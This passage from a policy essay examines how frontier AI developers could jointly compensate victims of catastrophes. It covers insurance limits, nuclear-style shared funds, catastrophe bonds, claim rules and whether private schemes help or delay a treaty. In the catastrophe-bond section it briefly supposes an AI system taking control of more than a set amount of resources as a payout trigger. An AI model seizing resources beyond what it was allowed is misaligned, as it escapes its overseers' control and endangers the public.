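Bankruptcy already limits what victims receive, so Trout proposes compulsory insurance and a liability cap well above what a developer could be expected to pay. Without a cap, premiums would be too high. If the cap were much higher than about $200 billion, Trout expects that developers would scale back their activity rather than take more care.

A $200 billion limit would have covered the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts at $125 billion. But it is only one-eightieth of the $16 trillion that the coronavirus pandemic is estimated to have cost the United States. A more basic objection, made in Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, is that insurance and compensation funds depend on someone being able to pay for harm afterwards, and nobody could compensate people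 for an existential catastrophe. The article concludes that only regulation before the fact, such as licensing and independent testing, would work for harm on that scale.

A voluntary agreement would probably start with a much lower limit than Trout's. Victims would lose little from the lower limit if it applied only to claims under the agreement, as it does under OPOL, the offshore operators' agreement, and they could still sue for the rest. The members should review the limit every year or two, since their revenue and the damage their models can do may grow quickly.

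### Insurance

Tanker owners already had insurers willing to back their agreement, but AI developers can't yet buy nearly enough cover for a catastrophe.

OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of insurance cover for new AI risks in 2025, though one source said the figure was much lower (Insurance Journal, 2025). An executive at the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company. Insurers are more worried that a fault in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once.

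The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that covers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. The head of Testudo, which specialises in AI insurance, says the largest developers would be willing to buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody offers it. Anthropic warns in the registration statement for its share sale that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

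Businesses that use AI may also be losing cover. Most AI risks that insurers now carry are "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither includes nor excludes them. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability cover for injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation. The insurer Berkley has written an exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals.

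By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers do not have to use the exclusions they file, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported in July that it was too early to know how many would. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called the exclusions a "backward step" and will recommend that clients look for another insurer if theirs imposes them.

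Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI, but these can also have gaps. One type covers only a named model used for its declared purpose. Another excludes "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, which could rule out most advanced models.

The agreement could therefore require each member to buy a few hundred million dollars of insurance, but probably not several billion. Members could cover part of the rest with a captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to insure its own risks. OpenAI has considered using one. A captive's money would have to be out of reach of the developer's other creditors.

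Insurers might offer more coverage if they could better estimate the likely losses. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government require insurers to price hypothetical AI disasters, as it has done for years with terrorist attacks.

### How reactor operators share the cost of an accident

Since insurance can't cover a very large loss, the members would need a common fund. The closest model is the arrangement Congress created for the US nuclear industry, which had the same problem. In the 1950s, private companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could ruin them and insurers would cover only part of the risk.

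The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability and put a federal guarantee behind their insurance. Reactor operators later took over most of the government's role. According to NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, published by the US nuclear regulator, the money now comes from these sources, in order:

1. Private insurance pays the first $500 million. Every reactor site must have this cover, which cost an average of about $1.1 million in 2025 for a site with one reactor.
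2. All operators share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the system, this provides about $15 billion.
3. If that may not be enough, operators can have to pay up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This adds about $750 million and brings the total to more than $16 billion.
4. Congress decides whether to provide further relief.

Suppose an accident caused $3.5 billion of damage. Insurance would pay $500 million, and the operators would share the other $3 billion at about $31.6 million per reactor. A company with four reactors would owe about $126 million however safely it had run them, because the system charges all large power reactors equally (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

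The operators pay only after an accident, so they do not have to keep $15 billion idle. They did not need the shared layer after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The insurers also gave evacuated families money for living expenses straight away, and AI developers could do the same after a large cyberattack.

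A $15 billion fund would be harder for AI developers to finance than for nuclear operators because fewer companies would share the cost. Each of 95 reactors has to contribute only $158 million, but each of five developers would have to contribute $3 billion. Price-Anderson is also compulsory, whereas a careful AI developer could refuse to join a voluntary fund with a reckless competitor.

Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents because the Price-Anderson Act covers them. Insurers are starting to exclude AI too, but no comparable system replaces the cover they are withdrawing.

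Some people in the industry have called for a government backstop for AI. Tran warns that this could leave the public with the losses while the companies keep the profits, and argues that the case for public money is weaker for AI than it was for vaccines or nuclear power.

### Common funds for AI

Friedman proposes that all frontier developers should pay when one of them causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the damages. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, based on measures such as the computing power it uses, the size of its models and its AI revenue. Besides compensating victims, this would give companies a reason to watch one another and share safety tools, since each might have to pay for a competitor's mistake.

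The obvious objection to sharing liability is moral hazard, since companies may take more risks when others will bear part of the cost. Friedman's main answer is that other companies should pay nothing until the responsible one has run out of money. But waiting that long could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or let a less careful buyer acquire its technology. Friedman therefore also considers starting the payments earlier, as loans that the responsible company must repay.

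Friedman adds that moral hazard already exists, because a developer that can't pay for a disaster leaves the cost with its victims. If the cost fell on competitors instead, they would have the knowledge and the motive to object. This argument is persuasive, but the proposal is a law binding every developer. Under a contract, members would need rules for refusing or expelling a company they considered too dangerous to guarantee.

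AI developers could use a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes one that would insure frontier developers, enforce standards and review incidents. The nuclear industry again offers a precedent. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants, and their mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO. Trout describes a case in which a company did not act on INPO's warnings, so INPO shared them with the company's board and the regulator, and two senior executives lost their jobs.

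AI developers may find it harder than nuclear operators to inspect one another. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* points out that algorithms are harder to count than nuclear materials, and model weights are easier to hide than a nuclear plant. Developers would also be reluctant to show competitors their most valuable secrets, so the mutual would need inspectors who did not work for any of them.

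Developers could also raise money from investors through catastrophe bonds, which Reti and Weil propose for AI in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Investors would put money into a separate company, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly return, and they would lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happened. Compensation for victims would not depend on the developer's solvency, because the money would already be set aside.

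The proposal assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand an extra four to six times that amount for taking such an uncertain risk. The developer's yearly payment would therefore be between:

2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%

2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years. Part of the price would depend on an independent index of each company's safety, so a careful developer would pay less.

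The main difficulty is defining the disaster that triggers payment. Investors could pay when a court orders damages, but that might take years. They could pay as soon as a measurable event occurs, such as an AI system taking control of more than a set amount of resources, but that event might not cause any harm. Reti and Weil suggest combining the two by setting money aside after the event and releasing it once a court confirms liability. Investors may also dislike the timing of their losses, because an AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall too.

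Bonds of $500 million would roughly double the insurance a developer can buy today. They would not cover a loss of several billion dollars, so the members would still need to guarantee one another.

### Who could claim

AI developers could go further than CRISTAL or the Compact by promising to pay any person, business or public body harmed by their models, and expressly giving those harmed the right to enforce the promise through arbitration.

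That right would mean little to a small clinic if it first had to hire lawyers in London. Tran describes a better model for small claims. During the COVID-19 pandemic, international programmes compensated people injured by vaccines without requiring proof of fault. They covered people in conflict zones and in countries whose courts or insurance markets were weak. An AI fund could let victims claim online, have independent staff decide most cases from documents, and reserve arbitration for large or disputed losses.

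The members would also have to choose how to value a loss. Suppose an AI system's error injures two nurses, who each miss a year of work. One earns $80,000 in the United States and the other $8,000 in Kenya. If the fund repaid lost wages, the American would receive ten times as much. A fixed payment for each type of injury would avoid this, but it could pay the American far less than she lost, and she might prefer to sue. Tran identifies such differences in national standards as an obstacle to any cross-border scheme.

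If claims exceeded the available money, the fund would have to decide whom to pay first. Under Price-Anderson, a federal court must approve a distribution plan before payments exceed 15% of the money available. An AI agreement could put injured people ahead of companies claiming lost profits.

### Exit

If an AI developer could leave the agreement as easily as CRISTAL's members could leave theirs, it might do so shortly before releasing a dangerous model, or after releasing one but before anyone discovered the damage.

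The agreement should tie a company's duties to the models it released as a member, so that leaving does not end them. Suppose the members made companies liable for five years after a model's release. A company that released a model in January 2028 and left that December would still owe compensation for harm the model caused until January 2033. It would also have to contribute to the shared cost of any accident that happened before it left. Any buyer of the company would take over both duties.

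The agreement would also have to give victims enough time to bring claims. The Future of Life Institute's bill gives them six years from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the injury. The Paris Convention originally gave victims of nuclear accidents ten years, and later amendments extended this to 30 for personal injuries. AI developers would probably want a limit toward the shorter end of this range, which would suit cyberattacks but might be too short for harm that develops slowly.

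### One loss, with and without a member

The following example shows how these clauses would work together. All the amounts are invented.

Five developers have signed an agreement. Each has $500 million of insurance and must pay up to another $2 billion from its own assets if its model causes damage. If that is not enough, each of the other four pays up to $1 billion.

A fault then causes one company's AI agents to delete records at thousands of businesses and hospitals around the world, and valid claims come to $8 billion. The table compares the outcome if the company is a member with the outcome if it is a smaller non-member with $200 million of insurance and $800 million of assets that courts can reach.

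| | Caused by a member | Caused by a holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own insurance | $500 million | $200 million |
| Company's own assets | $2 billion | $800 million |
| Other members | $4 billion | Nothing |
| Victims receive | $6.5 billion (81%) | $1 billion (12.5%) |
| Unpaid | $1.5 billion | $7 billion |

If a member were responsible and the fund reduced all claims in proportion, a hospital that lost $3 million would receive about $2.44 million. If the holdout were responsible, the hospital would receive $375,000, and only after suing and winning.

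Part of the difference comes from the holdout's size. But even if the holdout could pay $2.5 billion, as the member can, victims would receive only 31% of their losses, because nobody else would have promised to contribute.

The five members could agree to pay some of these victims too. If they contributed $2 billion in total, the victims of the smaller holdout would receive $3 billion, or 37.5%. The fund could then take over those victims' claims and sue the holdout. However, free cover would give other companies less reason to join. Tanker insurers had a similar fear about non-party states.

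### Why a holdout gains more when the promise is to prevent harm

Staying out of a compensation agreement saves a company the cost of membership, but ignoring an agreement to delay new models also lets it take customers from competitors that are waiting.

Suppose, again with invented amounts, that the same five developers consider two promises. Under the first, each pays $100 million a year for insurance and its expected share of other members' accidents. Under the second, all five delay their next models by six months, which costs each $500 million in sales. If one company releases its model anyway, it avoids that loss and takes $1.5 billion in sales from the others.

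| | Promise to pay for harm | Promise to delay new models |
|---|---|---|
| All five keep the promise | Each loses $100 million | Each loses $500 million |
| One breaks it: result for that company | Loses nothing | Gains $1.5 billion |
| One breaks it: result for each of the others | Loses $100 million | Loses $875 million |
| What the company gains by breaking ranks | $100 million | $2 billion |

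The company gains 20 times as much by breaking the second promise. The other four also suffer more, since each loses its original $500 million plus a quarter of the $1.5 billion. They would have a strong reason to abandon the delay too. If a company instead leaves the compensation agreement, the others can carry on much as before, because they no longer have to guarantee payment for that company's accidents.

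The table overstates the benefit of leaving the compensation agreement, because a holdout would have to pay for its own accidents without help. But the temptation to leave would grow after a disaster. In the $8 billion example, each of the other four members owes $1 billion, ten times the yearly cost of membership. The agreement should require members to provide security in advance, such as a bank guarantee, so that none can refuse to pay.

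A promise to pay might discourage companies from taking risks, but perhaps not enough. Suppose that releasing a model six months early would earn a company $2 billion but raise the chance of the $8 billion disaster by ten percentage points. If the company's liability were capped at $2.5 billion, its expected cost would rise by $250 million. Without a cap, the increase would be $800 million, still far less than the gain. Each of the other members would face an extra expected cost of $100 million, so they would have a reason to object, as Friedman hopes, but they might not be able to stop the release.

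### What could bring holdouts in

Business partners pressed tanker owners to join TOVALOP. AI developers have similar partners, but those partners have less influence or have not yet used it.

Suppliers of computing power could do the most damage to a developer that refused to join. Anthropic rents some of its computing power from xAI, a direct competitor, under a contract that either company can end on 90 days' notice. PitchBook (2026) estimates that an emergency move would cost Anthropic between $3 billion and $5 billion. A supplier that made joining the agreement a condition of such a contract would be hard to refuse, but if it also competed with its customer, it could face a claim under competition law. It would be harder to add conditions to other contracts. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next decade, most of which it cannot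 cancel.

Insurers have less power over AI developers than they had over tanker owners, because they cover little of the risk and the largest developers can pay many claims themselves. Insurers may have more influence over executives. David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that an insurer could sometimes deny cover to a company's directors because of a safety problem reported internally under the White House Accord. This would get the directors' attention, but it could also discourage staff from reporting problems.

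Business customers look more promising. A clinic whose insurance excludes generative AI would have good reason to choose a developer that had promised to pay injured patients. Lawyers already advise companies to ask AI suppliers for indemnities and proof of insurance, according to Bloomberg Law. If banks, hospitals and governments also asked suppliers to join the agreement, a developer that refused could lose far more than $100 million in sales.

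Governments have the strongest influence because they can set the same condition for every company that sells in their market. They could require developers either to join the agreement or to show equivalent cover, on the model of OPOL. This requirement would work less well for open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything.

### Could Chinese developers join?

A Chinese developer that wants European customers would have the same reasons to join as an American one. A developer that sells mainly in China would not, and American suppliers could do little to persuade it if it trained its models on Chinese chips. Tighter US limits on chip exports would further weaken the suppliers' influence, since a company that can't buy American chips loses nothing by ignoring their conditions.

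Chinese and American companies might also refuse to show their logs to examiners chosen by competitors from the other country. Tran expects strategic mistrust between the two countries to make agreements on liability and insurance difficult to negotiate. The members could reduce this problem by letting the Permanent Court of Arbitration appoint examiners from neutral countries. They could also base contributions on revenue, so that a smaller Chinese developer would owe less than Google.

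If one fund proved impossible, there could be two. The nuclear treaties developed this way, with the Paris and Vienna conventions operating separately until states adopted a protocol to connect them in the late 1980s. Before then, an accident in a country that belonged to one convention did not necessarily lead to compensation in a country that belonged to the other.

Chinese and American developers could similarly run separate funds with their own examiners, and each fund could promise to pay for damage that its members caused anywhere in the world. A Chinese hospital harmed by an American AI agent, for example, would claim from the American fund. Neither group would have to guarantee the other's debts or let the other inspect its models. But China has joined neither nuclear convention, so its government might not welcome even this looser arrangement. A Chinese developer would be unlikely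 to sign without the government's approval.

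## Do private schemes lead to a treaty or delay one?

A private scheme can make a treaty easier to agree on, or it can give governments a reason to do without one. The airlines' agreements of the 1990s are the best example of a scheme that helped prepare for a treaty, because governments used the same two levels of liability in the Montreal Convention. There is no equally clear example of a scheme that delayed one. In experiments, companies' voluntary steps have had mixed and often small effects on public support for new laws, though one study found that such steps also made officials and activists less demanding. AI developers have so far promised almost nothing that governments could copy into a liability treaty.

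### How a scheme can prepare a treaty

Treaty negotiators often have to choose limits and procedures that nobody has tried, and a private scheme can try them first. Suppose AI developers ran a compensation fund for five years and received 1,000 valid claims, of which 990 were for less than $5 million. Governments setting a liability limit could then estimate roughly how many victims it would leave without full compensation.

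Insurers would learn from the same claims what AI incidents cost, which might persuade them to sell more cover. A treaty could then make insurance compulsory, because companies would be able to buy it.

A private scheme can also weaken the industry's objections to a treaty. Companies that already pay to meet a contract's terms lose little if a treaty imposes the same ones, and they may want it to. If five developers each spent $100 million a year complying with an agreement that a sixth refused to join, a treaty binding all six would end the sixth developer's cost advantage.

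Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, mention research on a less friendly version of this motive, in which a company adopts strict standards to trigger tougher regulation and raise its rivals' costs. They also cite work suggesting that regulators may demand more from companies whose voluntary efforts show they can do more. Such efforts help governments learn what is feasible, but a company that expects greater demands in response may decide to do less.

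### How a scheme can delay one

The theory that private schemes cause delay starts from the fact that people who want a law passed have to organise, campaign and persuade politicians. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) shows how companies can voluntarily do just enough to make a campaign not worth the effort.

Suppose pollution from several factories costs a town $30 million. A law would reduce the damage to $10 million, but the residents would have to spend $10 million campaigning for it. They would still gain, because their total cost would fall to $20 million. Now suppose the factories voluntarily reduce the damage to $19 million. The law would then save the residents only another $9 million, less than the cost of the campaign, so they don't campaign.

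In this example, the residents end up $1 million better off than if they had fought for the law, even though the town has more pollution. Heading off a law can therefore benefit both sides. But the residents benefit only if the damage really falls. If the factories merely convinced them that it had fallen to $19 million, the residents would give up their campaign and still bear the full $30 million. An AI developer's claim to have made its models safer is harder to check than a drop in pollution, which people can measure.

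Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States. They used growth in the membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, and found that companies reduced their releases in response. Membership is an imperfect measure of the threat of regulation, since a company might also clean up because its customers or employees care more about the environment.

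*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) adds activists and consumer boycotts to a similar model. When a regulator is active, a company regulates itself to head off public rules, while activists use boycotts to make those rules more likely. Self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. No international regulator of AI exists, so developers currently have more reason to worry about national laws than about a treaty.

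Governments may also have their own reasons to wait. A treaty takes up parliamentary time and can antagonise a powerful industry. If a private fund already exists, a minister can tell voters that victims have some protection.

Private schemes can be mistaken for a cause of delay, however, because companies often step in after governments have failed. The Carnegie Endowment (1998), an American think tank, described voluntary initiatives emerging "in place of formal international law" on corporations after treaty negotiations had failed or achieved little. In such cases, the private scheme results from the lack of a treaty and may have done nothing to cause it.

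### Do voluntary steps weaken support for laws?

The strongest evidence that private schemes delay a treaty comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018), which reports experiments with three groups that can press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

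This suggests that an industry could avoid a costly law by getting all its members to agree on a small improvement. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, describes such broad but shallow promises as the most likely result when companies act together to reduce political pressure.

Later research casts doubt on how well the strategy works with the public. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, ran two experiments with more than 2,800 people, chosen to represent the US population.

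In one experiment, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste and others did not. The researchers also told some participants that the company supported a proposed bottle-deposit law, told others that it opposed the law, and told the rest nothing about its position. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the law. They made Coca-Cola seem more moral and credible, but did not make it better at persuading people to support or oppose the law.

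Kim and colleagues' other experiment was about neonicotinoids, insecticides that harm bees. They chose this issue because people might change their minds about it easily. Participants read about Walmart's efforts, backed by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, to reduce use of these insecticides. Support for regulation rose by about three points on a 100-point scale.

The answers suggested two opposing effects. People who read about Walmart's efforts were more likely to think that the problem was already being fixed, a belief associated with lower support for regulation. But they also thought Walmart was less likely to oppose new rules, which was associated with higher support. Private efforts can therefore prepare the way for regulation and delay it at the same time, by both raising and lowering the same person's support.

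Kim and colleagues also repeated the Malhotra experiment in which a whole industry takes part. They found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had taken in the information, support for regulation fell by less than two points out of 100, and the result was only marginally significant.

Dana and Nadler found in two studies that company announcements about a practice can increase support for a law requiring it. The effect varied with people's political views. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could mention companies' endorsements when explaining a proposal to the public.

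So a voluntary AI agreement is unlikely to greatly reduce public support for regulation. But Kim and colleagues ran their experiments only on the general public, not on activists and officials, whose views matter more for a treaty. Few voters follow treaty negotiations, while officials decide whether to start them and activists are often the only outsiders pressing for stronger terms.

Most of this research also concerns domestic environmental rules. In *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020) studied a question closer to the AI problem, whether a company's home country should regulate what it does in other countries. They found that voluntary initiatives can reduce public pressure for such regulation, possibly because people at home rarely see the harm and rely mostly on the company's own account.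 An American voter might similarly hear about a developer's compensation fund but never about the Kenyan hospital that the fund refused to pay.

### Would exposing a weak promise help?

If people lost faith in a voluntary scheme once critics exposed it, companies would struggle to avoid a law for long by making weak promises. Kolcava tested this in late 2019 with 2,112 Swiss adults of voting age. The experiment used two real cases, retailers' promises to reduce plastic waste and car importers' promises to sell more electric vehicles. Some participants read a neutral text, some read about the promises, and some read about the promises and then an accusation that the companies were greenwashing, or exaggerating what they did for the environment.

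The accusation made people think the companies' efforts were less effective, and made them less likely to believe that protecting the environment was in the companies' financial interest. But it changed their support for new laws only modestly. People on the political right, whose earlier views conflicted most with the accusation, were more likely to respond by supporting regulation.

A report that an AI company ignored its own safety policy might therefore damage the company's reputation without producing a law. A disaster could have a much larger effect than a paragraph in a survey, as the Exxon Valdez oil spill did on Congress. But if governments wait for a disaster before they act, the first victims will have only the private scheme to rely on.

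### Have AI promises prepared the way for a treaty?

Several developers and their employees have said that voluntary promises are not enough. The companies that signed the White House Accord wrote that its measures might later become law. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, Reuters reported. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, asks for an international effort.

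These statements make it harder for the industry to argue that any binding rule would be unworkable. But OpenAI could get the national rules it wants and still oppose a treaty that let foreign victims claim compensation. The employees come closer to asking for a treaty in their letter, but they can't commit their companies.

The Accord might produce some useful technical work. Kumari notes that the companies said they would meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. On the day they signed, Trump ordered officials to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. A law or treaty would need such a definition to settle which systems it covered.

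The wording of the Accord is much less useful. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, compares the Accord with the agreements CFIUS negotiates with companies. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Accord, the signatories say they "believe" that each company "should" have four layers of controls, and the official argues that nobody could prove a company had broken such a promise.

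The airlines' promise was much easier to turn into law because it set out exactly what an airline owed and when. To turn the Accord into a treaty, negotiators would first have to decide what counts as an adequate control, who may audit it and what happens if it fails.

AI developers have no compensation scheme for a liability treaty to build on. Even if they kept all their safety promises, governments would not learn how to value a hospital's lost data or divide the cost between two developers, and insurers would not gain a record of claims. If developers want to prepare for a liability treaty, they will have to start paying for harm under published rules.

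### Have AI promises delayed one?

The US government has praised self-regulation while opposing international rules. Trump said the Accord would involve "a tremendous self-policing aspect", according to Homeland Security News Wire. Seven weeks later, he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed global regulation of AI. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* describes the Accord as the White House's answer to growing calls for regulation.

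This fits the theory of delay, but it does not show that the Accord changed US policy. Trump would probably have taken the same position at APEC even if no company had signed anything. A private scheme can delay US membership of a treaty only if the United States would otherwise have been willing to join.

The record under Biden is mixed too. The first White House commitments did not stop the United States from signing the Council of Europe's AI convention 14 months later. But American officials had pressed for the option to take "other appropriate measures" towards private companies, and a government that ratified the convention could try to present a voluntary accord as one of those measures. The private scheme could then reduce the treaty's practical effect without delaying it.

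Other politicians are still asking for binding rules. The European Parliament's call for an international agreement and the latest revision of the FRONTIER Act both came after the Accord.

Financial regulators had begun to act before the Accord. According to PYMNTS, the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The requirement gives the public some protection, but it puts the duty on possible victims instead of on the companies whose models might be used to attack them.

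The public also seems to want more than company promises. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment in which people compared ways of regulating AI. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority and international rules to national ones, whether AI was used in the workplace, policing or warfare. People who trusted technology companies were not significantly less supportive of regulation than those who didn't. The study appeared in July, two months before the Accord, so it can't show whether the Accord has changed public opinion.

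The Accord may also include too few developers to delay a treaty much. Malhotra and colleagues found that private schemes had the strongest effect when a whole industry took part, but Microsoft, Amazon and every Chinese developer are outside the Accord. An agreement that included them would protect more people, but it might also give governments a better excuse to put off a treaty.

### How to tell preparation from delay

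Companies may sincerely support a treaty and still end up delaying it, so their stated motives are weak evidence of whether a private scheme will lead to one. The scheme's terms and how companies and governments use it are better evidence.

| What to check | Sign of preparation | Sign of delay |
|---|---|---|
| How the scheme ends | It gives way to a treaty and has a date for review | It depends on governments not passing a law |
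| Claims and incidents | Companies publish their number, cause and cost | Companies keep them confidential |
| Position in treaty talks | Companies support the terms they already accept by contract | Companies oppose those terms |
| Use by governments | Officials use the scheme to draft binding rules | Officials cite it as a reason not to negotiate |

Wang and colleagues note that the 2023 White House commitments were meant to apply alongside existing laws until regulations covered the same issues. This avoids a conflict between private promises and public rules, but it puts no pressure on a government that is happy to leave the promises in place.

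A fixed expiry date would apply more pressure but could leave victims with nothing, as the end of TOVALOP might have done in countries outside the oil treaties. AI developers could instead promise to publish their full claims record after five years and propose treaty terms based on it. They would keep paying victims in the meantime.

A fund might receive only three claims in five years because the industry it covers is very safe, because its rules discourage victims from claiming, or because some victims don't know that they have a claim. PYMNTS reports that some of the organisations whose systems OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into never noticed. To show how safe the industry is, developers would therefore have to publish the incidents they found in their own records as well as the claims they received. The Accord doesn't require them to publish even audit results.

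The best test of whether a company's private commitment is meant to prepare for a treaty may be whether the company supports the same terms in treaty talks. The seed companies would have failed this test, since they opposed strict liability in the talks but accepted it in their Compact. If AI developers signed a contract to pay foreign victims and then lobbied against a treaty with the same terms, it would be hard to believe that the contract was meant to prepare for one. They might have a good reason to oppose other parts of the treaty, such as a much higher liability limit, so the comparison should be made term by term.

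The Super Intelligence Force's report, due around the beginning of February 2027, could give an early sign of how the US government means to use the Accord. It could recommend turning the Accord's controls into law or cite them as a reason no law is needed.
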